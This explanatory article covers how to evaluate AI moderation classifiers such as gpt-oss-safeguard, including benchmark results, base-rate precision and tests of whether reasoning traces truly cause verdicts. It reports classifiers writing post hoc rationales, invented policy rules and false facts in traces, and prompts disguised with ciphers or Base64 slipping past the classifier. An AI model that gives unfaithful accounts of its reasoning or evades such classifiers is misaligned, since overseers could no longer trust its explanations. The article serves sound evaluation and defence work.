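Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags are correct, so precision is about 31%. If the platform automatically removed every flagged message, more than two in three removals would be mistakes. The false-positive rate looks small, but there are 99 times as many non-violating messages as violations. Catching every violation would raise precision only to about 34%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%.

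Overall accuracy would hide the problem. This classifier is right about 97.9% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

Many benchmarks report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also depends on the base rate. On a test set in which half the messages violate the policy, the same classifier would have a precision of about 98% and an F1 of 94%. On the platform's traffic, its F1 would be 46%. A platform should therefore take recall and the false-positive rate from a benchmark, if the benchmark reports them, and calculate precision from its own base rate. This calculation still assumes that the benchmark's content is about as difficult to classify as the platform's.

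### What a sample can support

If the classifier agrees with the reference label on 380 of 400 randomly chosen posts, its estimated accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 percentage points either way. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or for differences between this month's posts and next month's.

A sample with no errors also leaves some doubt. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems for screening chatbot traffic, and its test of user requests includes 300 harmless ones. A system that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate near 1%, which on the platform above would mean about 9,900 wrong flags. The true number could be higher, because the test leaves out borderline requests.

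Waibl and colleagues ran their content-moderation tests five times, which is sensible for models whose output can vary. Repeating the tests shows how stable the verdicts are, but five runs on 400 posts still give a sample of only 400 posts.

Recall is the hardest rate to measure because violations are scarce. ModerationBench's random set contains only about 27 violating posts, so a recall of 67% has an interval from roughly 48% to 81%. At the platform's base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about 10 violations.

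The usual remedy is to sample flagged and unflagged messages separately, then weight each group by its size. This measures precision with little reviewing, but recall remains hard to estimate. Suppose the platform checks 2,000 of its 971,200 unflagged messages and finds 2 violations. Scaled up, the estimate is about 970 misses, with a confidence interval from roughly 120 to 3,500. With 9,000 correct flags, recall could be between about 72% and 99%.

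The platform can narrow this range by sampling more heavily from unflagged messages that look suspicious, as long as it records each message's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. ModerationBench's third set consists of the 1,000 unflagged posts most similar to flagged ones. It contained 346 violations, so this was an efficient way to find misses, but it can't show how many violations Bluesky missed in total because less similar posts had no chance of selection.

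### OpenAI's published scores

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal dataset and two public ones. For the internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy.

| Model | Exact match on all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
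| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Exact matching is a harsh measure because the classifier must be right on every policy at once, so a score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. For example, a classifier that judges five policies independently and is right on each just under 86% of the time will be right on all five about 46% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so five is only an illustration. With two policies, the same score would imply about 68% accuracy on each, and with ten, about 93%. Mistakes tend to cluster on difficult posts, and if they did here, accuracy on each policy would be lower than these figures suggest.

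The internal test is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting errors. The additional training seems to have helped, since both safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they started from by more than 11 percentage points. The 20b model leads gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 points, and without a sample size or confidence interval there is no good reason to treat that lead as real. OpenAI also doesn't separate missed violations from wrong flags, so a platform can't use these results in a base-rate calculation.

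The public sets have a different weakness, because the people who labeled them worked from older or otherwise different instructions than the models did. For the 2022 set, OpenAI gave the models its internal safety policies, after adapting one to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, which consists of real queries to an open-source chatbot, it used a short handwritten prompt that drew on some of those policies. Some apparent errors may therefore be cases where the classifier followed its policy correctly and the label reflected another rule. The differences between models are also small, and OpenAI says the gap between gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner on the 2022 set is not statistically significant.

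The tables also omit the comparison many platforms would want most, with a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI concedes that this older design can still do better, but the size of the gap is unknown. A platform that already has a large store of moderators' decisions should train such a classifier and test both on the same sample.

### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply a long written policy. The benchmark, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. Level 0 has about 16 rules that apply independently. Level 1 adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can tighten one, for a total of about 29 rules. Level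 2 has about 33 rules and expresses them in an invented framework with unfamiliar terms, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

The model must return the exact set of rules that the conversation breaks, five to seven on average. Zhang and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the model judges one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised for it.

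| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

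Exact matching over this many rules is even stricter than in OpenAI's test. If errors were independent, an exact-match score of 38.6% on 16 rules would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each rule. But strict scoring alone can't explain the fall to 2.0% at level 1, because the larger model reached 42.3% at the same level when it judged the rules separately. It seems that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply most individual rules but often fails when it has to work out how dozens of them interact.

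A platform whose policy has many exceptions should test one rule at a time as well as the whole policy. Judging rules separately takes more computation, since a 29-rule policy needs 29 runs for each conversation. Someone also has to work out which exceptions belong with which rule, which the researchers had already done in this experiment. The forum's policy has only five numbered rules and a line on precedence, so its results would probably be better than the level 1 scores, but the forum would have to check.

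Some of the labels may be wrong. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote among three models decided which rules each conversation broke. Human experts then reviewed a random sample and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. The researchers removed the cases that the experts disputed, but any labeling errors outside the sample remain. Exact matching magnifies label errors as well as model errors. If 1% of the rule labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, about 15% of the level 0 cases would have a wrong answer key. Zhang and colleagues did not measure trained human reviewers' performance on the task, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

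The scores also exclude cases in which a model refused to answer. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b refused in 4.0% of cases when it was given whole policies. A live platform would still have to block those messages, allow them or send them to a person.

### TRACE

TRACE sets a simpler task, in which a classifier only has to decide whether content is safe. Wu and colleagues collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and had four models respond to them, including two that researchers had modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. This produced 5,000 usable combinations of prompt, intermediate reasoning and final reply. Three other models labelled each part, and the majority decided the label. People relabelled an item if none of the models in the majority could support its label with an exact quotation from the text.

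| Classifier | F1 on prompts | F1 on the chatbot's reasoning | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did well, but PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, both less than half its size, beat it on all three tasks. PolyGuard returns only labels, and its developers trained it on 1.91 million examples. Its lead is consistent with OpenAI's admission that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better, but doesn't prove it, because the models differ in many other ways. The labels used for scoring may also have favoured PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, because both classifiers descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, as does one of the three models that voted on those labels.

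Wu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard missed unsafe content considerably more often than it flagged safe content. This matters especially for a platform that uses the model to decide what moderators see, because moderators would never see the misses. In one case, the classifier treated a piece of crude, sexually suggestive comic writing as harmless humour. It also wrongly flagged some safe content, including a general overview of investment products that it treated as unqualified financial advice.

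A classifier can also give the correct label but cite the wrong rule. When Wu and colleagues asked four of the classifiers to name each prompt's risk category, the best, gpt-oss-safeguard, had an F1 of only 62.3%. A user who appeals a removal needs to know which rule the platform applied, so an evaluator should score the rule separately from the label.

Averages can hide much worse results on particular kinds of content. On prompts disguised with a cipher or a text encoding such as Base64, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 fell to 15.2%. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues limited each classifier's output to 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model that tries to decode a message could reach that limit before it gives a verdict.

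Like many benchmarks, TRACE contains a far higher share of unsafe content than ordinary traffic. About 57% of its prompts are unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random Bluesky posts, so a platform should expect lower precision than these F1 scores suggest.

### What open weights add to a test

Results for the same model can differ widely between studies. OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat, while Suleymanov and colleagues report 32% on a sample of 270 items from the same dataset. A difference in setup probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI describes ToxicChat as a benchmark of user queries, but Suleymanov and colleagues designed their test around chatbots' responses, and none of the systems they tested scored above 58% on the sample. In their average across eight datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also scored slightly lower than the ordinary gpt-oss-20b with a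 simple prompt (78% against 81%), whereas OpenAI ranks it higher.

Because OpenAI lets anyone download and use the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a third group can investigate disagreements like this by running the model on the same 270 items with each team's policy to see which difference matters. The group can also repeat the test later on exactly the same model.

An outsider can't reproduce the 46.3% figure, even with the weights, because OpenAI has not released the internal test set or its policies. For the two public datasets, OpenAI's report does not include the prompts or state the reasoning effort behind the scores. Publishing a test set of a few hundred posts, with the policy and the experts' original labels, would allow a much closer check.

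The weights also don't provide reference labels for anyone else's policy. The forum still has to find people who understand its rules and pay or persuade them to label posts. Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute because they follow other policies and may contain mistakes. Suleymanov and colleagues report wrong labels in some established benchmarks.

Even with open weights, outsiders also can't rule out contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training and its score partly reflects memory. The 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat were both public well before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, and the training data is private, so outsiders can't check for overlap. Such overlap can arise easily. TRACE takes its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, a dataset also used to train Octopus, one of the 18 classifiers it compares. Octopus still scored below gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts,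 so exposure doesn't guarantee a high score, but it does make Octopus's result hard to interpret.

Waibl and colleagues reduced this risk by writing some of their test items themselves and having a model paraphrase the machine-written ones. A platform can do so more easily by testing on recent posts, because the weights it downloaded do not change. Posts written after October 2025 can't have been in the training data of a model released that month, unless they copy older text. The test stays clean as long as the forum keeps these posts separate from the examples it uses to revise the policy.

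## Checking whether the written reasoning explains the verdict

A classifier can score well on accuracy and still write reasons that have little to do with its verdicts. An evaluator can find many traces that cannot be good explanations by comparing stored traces with the policy, the content and the verdict. To learn whether a trace affected the verdict, the evaluator has to change the trace or the content, run the classifier again and see whether the verdict changes. The experiments published so far suggest that some classifiers can be accurate without their traces, but they don't establish whether the traces are faithful.

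### Scoring the text

*ConsisGuard* turns policy grounding and decision entailment into scores and combines them:

consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

A language model gives scores of up to 10. For decision entailment, a 10 means that the rationale fully supports the decision, and scores of 1 to 3 mean that the two flatly contradict each other. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, but the paper doesn't report the value it used.

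An evaluator should keep the two scores separate, because different faults can produce the same combined score. If λ is 0.5, a trace that applies the policy correctly (9) but precedes a contradictory verdict (2) gets 5.5, and so does a trace that misreads the policy (2) but precedes a verdict consistent with the misreading (9). Software can often detect the contradiction by comparing the trace's conclusion with the label, but detecting the misreading requires a person or model that can interpret the policy correctly.

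*ConsisGuard* divides entailment failures into two errors. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the classifier passes the content. An example from the gaming forum would be a trace that identifies a request for a cheat seller and cites C1, followed by a verdict of 0. In over-enforcement, the rationale gives reasons why there is no violation but the classifier blocks the content. An example would be a trace that cites A1, which allows general questions about detection, followed by a verdict of 1. The forum should count the two errors separately because under-enforcement lets prohibited posts through, while over-enforcement removes permitted ones.

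*ConsisGuard* shows the rates of these errors only in a chart, but *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* gives figures from human readers. Its classifier, ARBITER, writes a case for calling a prompt safe, a case for calling it unsafe, and a deliberation that should choose between them. Two people read the traces for 200 prompts, half of them safe. They judged that the deliberation matched the final label in about 85% of cases and the correct label in about 80%. They agreed on 97.5% of the prompts, so the mismatches are unlikely to come from differences in individual judgment.

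The developers limited each deliberation to 40 tokens, so some mismatches may be unfinished deliberations rather than contradictions. Even so, the labels seem to have been right more often than the reasoning. ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that about 86% of its labels would be correct on a balanced sample like this one, compared with 80% of its deliberations. If the sample was typical, some labels must have depended on something other than the deliberation's conclusion. The training may have encouraged this by weighting the label ten times as heavily as the reasoning.

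### What a high consistency score is worth

*ConsisGuard* also uses its scores to train a classifier. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the policy, the content and the correct label, and had it write a rationale for that label. They kept the rationales that scored above a threshold and trained smaller models on them. A further training stage, described below, adjusted the models' internal states. The table compares the finished 7-billion-parameter classifier with its base model before this training and with models trained by two other methods, DPO and KTO. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, and KTO from single outputs marked as good or bad.

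| Model | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies | Consistency on prompts | Consistency on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94% | 68.05% | 8.39 | 8.50 |
| KTO | 77.30% | 76.28% | 9.30 | 9.46 |
| DPO | 80.69% | 80.88% | 9.65 | 9.71 |
| ConsisGuard | 81.58% | 81.65% | 9.36 | 9.42 |

Training improved both accuracy and consistency, and groups of cases with lower consistency had lower F1 scores. A platform could therefore use low consistency scores to select cases for human review. But more consistent methods were not always more accurate. DPO had the highest consistency but not the highest F1, and on replies KTO was slightly more consistent than ConsisGuard, though its F1 was more than 5 percentage points lower. A classifier can apparently learn to write rationales that fit its verdicts without getting more of the verdicts right.

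The scores are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Another table in the same paper gives the base model a consistency of 8.02 on prompts instead of 8.39, with identical F1 scores. That unexplained difference of 0.37 is larger than the gap between DPO and ConsisGuard. The evaluation is also partly circular, because the classifier is trained on rationales that the scoring method favours, and the same method then measures the improvement.

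The judge's instructions also mix decision entailment with how well the rationale analyzes the content. When scoring entailment, the judge must deduct points if the rationale overlooks context or misses a type of harm. A trace could therefore lose points for entailment even though its verdict follows perfectly from its reasoning.

*ConsisGuard* acknowledges that scores from a judge model may inherit that model's biases and that more human validation would help. Before using a judge, a forum could have moderators score a hundred or so traces, including some with deliberate contradictions, and check how often the judge finds the contradictions. The forum should give the judge the policy version that was in force at the time of each decision.

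### Invented rules and invented facts

The judge should also check whether a trace cites rules that don't exist. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's traces can contain invented policy language, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

A text search can find some fabrications in a trace, such as a citation of rule C3 when the forum's policy stops at C2, or a quotation that appears in neither the policy nor the post. False paraphrases are harder to find because a reader or a judge has to compare them with the policy. For example, "The policy bans discussion of anti-cheat software" contradicts A1 but could pass for a summary of the forum's rules.

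A trace can also invent facts about the world. It might state, for example, that a program named in a post is a well-known aimbot. Neither the policy nor the post can confirm this, so someone has to look it up. In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% wrongly without internet access, and the 20b model answered 7.2% correctly and 89.6% wrongly. These questions test the models as chatbots, so the rates don't carry over to moderation, but they give some reason to check a factual claim in a trace before trusting it, even if it is stated confidently.

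An invented rule doesn't always affect the verdict. The classifier might mention C3 but base its verdict on C1, or it might reach the verdict in some other way and generate C3 as a plausible justification. The text is the same in all these cases, so the evaluator has to run an experiment to find out whether C3 affected the verdict.

### Does the trace make a difference?

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, the paper that introduces LeanGuard, gives the most direct comparison of a classifier trained with and without written reasoning. Dongbin Na trained the same small language model in two ways on a public dataset of 127,465 examples, each with correct labels and a reasoning trace. One version learned to write the trace and then the label, and the other only the label. Both used the same optimiser and training schedule. Averaged over three training runs, the F1 was 81.35% with reasoning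 and 81.42% without it. Scores varied between runs by up to about 0.4 points, so the 0.07-point difference is not meaningful.

The dataset comes from GuardReasoner, a family of reasoning classifiers. The released GuardReasoner model of the same size, which had an extra stage of training, scored 82.05%, at most 0.63 points higher than a model that wrote no reasoning and needed much less compute. Removing the reasoning from T5, an older kind of model, raised its F1 from 72.97% to 80.02%, but according to the paper this is weaker evidence because T5 may have had trouble generating long outputs.

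ARBITER's developers, a different team, ran a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it separately on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. With ordinary training, adding a simple reasoning trace lowered F1 in all nine comparisons. With ARBITER's two-sided reasoning and a new training method that gave more weight to the label, the model beat the no-reasoning version in eight of the nine. The experiment didn't include a no-reasoning model trained with the new method, so the gain may come from the training method alone.

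These results are better evidence about whether a classifier should reason than about whether its reasoning is faithful. A model trained without traces learns to do the whole task internally, but a model trained with traces may have come to rely on them to reach the same accuracy. Na also cites a 2025 study by Sprague and colleagues, which found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems. Na expects written reasoning to be more useful for policies with several interacting rules.

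Na tested a reasoning classifier by having it write new reasoning traces for the same inputs. The final verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) repeated the test on a 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner model that handles images as well as text. With five traces for each input, the verdict differed between traces in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Trace length had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03).

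Na concludes that the reasoning is probably post hoc, written to justify a verdict the classifier has already reached. The second paper also introduces ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier that writes no reasoning trace. It had a slightly higher F1 than the reasoning model on replies (77.31% against 76.56%) but a lower one on prompts (75.91% against 78.71%). Na acknowledges that this is not a controlled test of the reasoning, since the two classifiers also differ in their underlying models and training objectives. The two papers are not independent replications either, because they have the same author and both test GuardReasoner models.

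### Why stable verdicts don't show rationalisation

Resampling can't support Na's conclusion by itself, because sound reasoning would also produce stable verdicts. If a post plainly asks for a cheat seller and the policy plainly bans such requests, a classifier that works through the rules should reach a verdict of 1 every time, however it words the steps, and so would one that decides at once and then writes a justification.

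The formal version of Na's argument has the same gap. It defines ε as a limit on how often the final verdict differs from the one the classifier would give from the content alone, before any reasoning. If ε is small, the reasoning rarely corrects a mistake. Na estimates ε by resampling, but resampling only compares verdicts given after a reasoning trace. If the classifier's initial verdict on a post was wrong and its reasoning corrected it every time, the resampled verdicts would all agree, even though the reasoning had changed the outcome in every run.

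Na also argues from information theory that the trace can't contain information about the correct label that the content lacks, because the classifier generates the trace from the content. In symbols, I(Y; R | X) = 0, where Y is the correct label, R the trace and X the content. Na concedes that this is almost true by definition. It also leaves open whether the trace makes the answer easier to compute. For example, the written steps of a long multiplication add no information to the two numbers, but most people need them to get the product.

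The few verdicts that did change are the best evidence in these experiments that traces can affect verdicts. The content was the same and the trace was different, so the trace must have caused the change unless random variation in generating the verdict did. That variation was probably small in the image-and-text classifier, because once the trace was complete, the model gave one of the two verdicts a probability close to 100% in 99.8% of cases. Resampling therefore suggests that the trace affects at least a small share of verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the trace affects the rest.

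Resampling is still worth doing for the forum because it measures how often verdicts change by chance. If new traces change 5% of verdicts, an edit to the trace that changes 6% has probably had no effect. The posts whose verdicts change under resampling are also good candidates for human review.

### Cutting, editing and replacing traces

To tell reasoning from rationalisation, the tester has to make the trace differ from what the classifier would otherwise have written. The table lists six ways to do this for the forum's question about how the anti-cheat software works. The original trace for that question cites A1, and the verdict is 0.

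| Change to the trace | Example | What a changed verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The classifier gives its verdict straight after the post | The classifier needed the trace for this post |
| Cut it short | Keep the first quarter, half or three-quarters | The missing part mattered |
| Edit one step | "A1 allows" becomes "A1 bans" | The verdict depends on that step |
| Reword one step | "A1 allows" becomes "A1 permits" | The wording has an effect apart from the meaning |
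| Replace it with a trace for the opposite verdict | The new trace argues that C2 applies | The trace can outweigh the content |
| Replace it with filler | Neutral text of the same length | The meaning of the trace matters, and not only the extra computation |

Na's experiments don't include a comparison with the trace removed, which would show the verdict the classifier gives from the content alone. Cutting the trace at several points then shows when the verdict settles. If the verdict is already 0 before the trace mentions any rule, the later discussion of A1 and C2 probably had little effect on it.

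Anyone can run these tests on an open-weight classifier, because whoever runs the model controls all the text that precedes the next word. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the tester can write the beginning of the reasoning channel, close it at any point and have the model continue in the verdict channel. A company that offers a classifier only through its own interface may return the trace but doesn't have to accept an altered one. An outsider could still resample verdicts and change the content being classified, but would depend on the company for everything in the table.

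Suppose the forum tests 200 posts and finds that resampling changes 10 verdicts, removing the trace changes 14, and replacing the trace with one that argues for the opposite verdict changes 160. The classifier would reach the same verdict on most posts without a trace, but the verdict usually matches the trace's argument when there is one. An invented rule in the trace could therefore lead to a wrong verdict, so the forum should take OpenAI's warning more seriously than the first two tests alone would suggest.

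The classifier may behave oddly when given an altered trace, because its training included no half-finished or self-contradictory reasoning. The rewording test partly checks for this. If the verdict changes when "allows" is replaced with "permits", the classifier is reacting to more than the logic. If resampling has produced traces for both verdicts on the same post, the tester can also use the classifier's own text instead of writing a replacement.

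Editing the text also leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged, so if a tester deletes a step, the classifier may still carry it out internally. Tutek and colleagues (2025), cited in *ConsisGuard*, address this by making a model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checking whether its answer changes. This method requires access to the weights because unlearning changes them.

Even a trace that controls the verdict can misrepresent the reasons for it. In the forum posts discussed earlier, replacing "anti-cheat" with "detection software" changed the verdicts. The original wording might have led the classifier to write about A1, and that discussion might then have produced the 0. Editing the trace would change the verdict, but the trace would not mention the word that led to the discussion of A1. ARBITER's developers cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that written reasoning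 can look plausible without reflecting the actual basis of an answer. *ConsisGuard* draws a similar conclusion from several 2025 studies of language models, in which the stated reasons were sometimes inconsistent with the answer or only weakly connected to it. Finding an influence that the trace omits requires changing the content as well as the trace.

### Removing the words a classifier cites

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested this kind of change on a classifier that highlights words instead of writing a trace. One part of the model labels the prompt as safe or unsafe, and another marks the words that make it unsafe. Both parts share the same internal representation of the text. To test whether the highlights were faithful, Islam and Surdeanu masked the one, two or three words that the model marked with the most confidence, then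 ran the classifier again. The table shows the F1 of the largest version (304 million parameters) when its training and test data came from the same source.

| Dataset | Nothing masked | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.75% | 66.11% | 50.31% | 37.80% |
| WildGuardMix | 87.97% | 83.91% | 80.15% | 77.68% |
| ToxicChat | 79.76% | 70.94% | 63.23% | 56.84% |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier relies on the highlighted words and that its explanations are therefore faithful. The drops in F1 do show that the words matter, especially on AEGIS2.0, but the main results don't include a comparison with masking random words. The 10-point drop on WildGuardMix would be good evidence for their conclusion if masking three random words had no effect, but not if it lowered F1 by the same amount.

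Masking also changes what the prompt means. Without "kill", the prompt "How to kill someone?" is no longer clearly unsafe. The classifier would be right to call it safe, but the test counts that as an error because it keeps the original label. Almost any competent classifier would therefore do worse, whatever explanation it gave. A more informative comparison would mask suspicious words that the classifier did not highlight. If masking them lowered F1 just as much, the highlights would omit part of the explanation.

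The paper also scores the highlights against reference labels, but matching those labels shows that an explanation is plausible, not necessarily that it is faithful. On AEGIS2.0, the highlights had an F1 of 79.60%, compared with 45.94% for SHAP, an older method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's output. GPT-4o-mini created the reference labels by selecting the words it identified as making a prompt unsafe. SHAP's low score might mean that its estimates are poor, or that the classifier it examined depended on words that neither GPT-4o-mini nor a person would have chosen, which an auditor would want to know.

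ARBITER's developers refined the deletion test for the phrases their classifier gives as evidence. They used only prompts that the classifier had correctly called unsafe, deleted the first one, two or three cited phrases or all of them, and measured the average fall in the probability of an unsafe verdict:

comprehensiveness = average of (probability before deletion − probability after deletion)

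This test doesn't depend on whether the original label still fits the shortened prompt, and it can detect a loss of confidence too small to change the verdict. According to the paper, the classifier relies on the phrases it cites. The test covers only those phrases, not the deliberation, so it can't explain the mismatches that the human readers found.

The forum could adapt the method to a written trace. For each post, the tester would delete the words that the trace quotes and, in a separate run, the same number of other words. The tester could also change details that the trace ignores, such as the writer's dialect or the name of the game. If the verdict changes only when the quoted words are deleted, that supports the trace. Similar changes to the policy, such as removing the rule that the trace cites, would test whether the verdict depends on that rule.

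### Looking inside the classifier

Open weights also let researchers examine the numbers a classifier computes between reading a post and giving its verdict. In the LeanGuard paper, Na used a probe, a simple classifier trained on another model's internal states. Na trained it on the reasoning model's state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the trace. The probe's confidence in the harmful class was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end. Na infers that the model's verdict was set before it wrote the reasoning.

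A probe reading of 0.67 both early and late in the trace is not enough to show that the model decided early. A probe that returned 0.67 for every input would give the same result, and the paper doesn't report how accurately the probe predicts the verdict. A useful control would be to check whether readings are high from the start of the trace for posts the model later flags, and low for posts it later allows. Posts whose verdicts change on resampling would be even more informative. If the early reading is the same whichever verdict follows, the model had not yet decided. Even if the model leans strongly toward a verdict early on, later reasoning could still overturn it.

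The study of images and text offers another kind of internal evidence, the model's attention, which measures how much it draws on each part of its input. When it gave its verdict, the reasoning classifier directed only about 6% of its attention to the image, compared with the 47% that an even spread would give. Na suggests that a model that attends so little to the image can't be reasoning much about it, but acknowledges that attention figures don't prove this. If the trace had already described the image, the model could take what it needed from that description, and low attention to the image would then suggest that the verdict drew on the trace.

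*ConsisGuard* uses causal tracing to identify which of a model's attention heads, small units that move information between words, have the greatest effect on a particular output. One set of heads was associated with writing the rationale and another with the decision, and the two sets only partly overlapped. The sets also varied between models, so finding them in one classifier doesn't show where they are in another.

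The researchers then added up the average activity of each set, which gave them one vector for deliberation (v_R) and one for the decision (v_Y). They computed the same vectors from cases with high consistency scores (v_R* and v_Y*) and trained the classifier to reduce the differences:

‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms bring each vector closer to its reference. The last, weighted by η, preserves the relationship between the vectors. Training the heads identified by causal tracing worked better than applying the same training to random heads or to the model's final layer, so the identified heads do seem relevant to the task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra stage raised consistency on prompts from 9.11 to 9.39 and F1 from 81.10% to 81.58%.

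The trace may still not cause the verdict after this training. The reference vectors come from cases where the judge rated the text highly, so the training makes the classifier's internal activity resemble its activity in those cases. A stronger test would disrupt the deliberation heads while the classifier writes its trace, leave the decision heads alone, and check whether the verdict changes. *ConsisGuard* does not claim that the selected heads fully explain the classifier's behaviour.

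### Testing gpt-oss-safeguard

Neither of Na's papers tested gpt-oss-safeguard, and there are good reasons to doubt that their results apply to it. GuardReasoner learned from traces that another model had written to support the correct label. A classifier trained to imitate such traces could easily learn to justify verdicts without learning to reach them by reasoning. This concern applies most clearly to the text-only GuardReasoner models. The developers of the version for images and text describe its training as "reinforced reasoning", so it probably learned from more than imitation.

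OpenAI put no direct pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's traces and probably rewarded the model for correct verdicts, as it did with Safety Reasoner. Such a reward could favour useful reasoning, because it reinforces steps that lead to better verdicts. But if the model could already reach the right verdict without a trace, the reward would not help make the trace accurate. An experiment on the released weights could show which of these happened.

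The easiest experiment is for the forum to run the same posts at low, medium and high reasoning effort and compare the verdicts. This doesn't involve altering the traces, so the classifier stays close to the conditions it was trained for. If the verdicts hardly change, the next step is to remove the trace.

The tester should repeat the experiment with a harder policy. On the forum's five short rules, gpt-oss-safeguard may well detect a violation immediately. With dozens of rules and exceptions, as at the higher levels of SafePyramid, the verdict requires more reasoning, and removing the trace might change many more verdicts. The tester therefore shouldn't generalise from one policy to the whole model, and should test the 20b and 120b versions separately.

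Whether the trace explains the verdict affects what a platform can honestly tell its users. A moderator who sends a player the trace after removing a post can accurately call it the reasoning the classifier generated. To call it the reason for the removal, the platform would need results from its own model and policy showing that this reasoning caused the verdict.

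## Checking whether the verdict follows the policy's meaning

Suppose someone on the gaming forum asks where to buy an aimbot. The classifier flags the post and cites C1, which bans requests for sellers of cheats. The label and the rule applied in the trace are both correct. But the classifier may have learned in training that posts like this are usually violations, flagged it for that reason, and then picked the closest rule on the list. If the forum later changed its policy to allow such requests, a classifier relying on that learned pattern would keep flagging them.

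Policy invariance means that verdicts stay the same when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and move the right way when the meaning changes. A developer can check it with three tests:

- Reword the policy without changing its meaning. Verdicts should stay the same.
- Make the policy stricter or more lenient. Verdicts should move in the expected direction, and only on posts that the change affects.
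- Remove only the rule that a post breaks. The verdict should change to allowed.

The rewording test is not enough alone, because a classifier that ignored the policy would pass it perfectly.

A high benchmark score can be weak evidence that a classifier used the policy, because the conversations alone may contain clues to the verdict. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple word-counting model on conversations from DynaBench, a benchmark of custom policies, without giving it the policies. When trained on part of the test set and scored on the rest, the model ranked violating conversations above permitted ones about 98% of the time. The same kind of model did little better than guessing when trained on DynaBench's separate training data, so the clues seem peculiar to the test set.

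### Rewording the policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran the rewording and strictness tests on general-purpose language models that judge the behaviour of AI agents. Each judge read a record of an agent's actions and a six-point safety policy, then returned "safe" or "unsafe". The method also applies to dedicated safety classifiers, but the error rates may not, because none of the judges was one.

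The 500 records in the pool came from two benchmarks, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a record clear if the labels agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and chose 150 of each. GPT-5.4-mini judged the whole pool, and the other models judged smaller samples.

A separate model rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning. The first rewrite changed the grammar, for example from active to passive, and the second replaced words with synonyms. The third moved exceptions to the front, so that a ban on sharing private information without authorization began by stating when sharing is acceptable.

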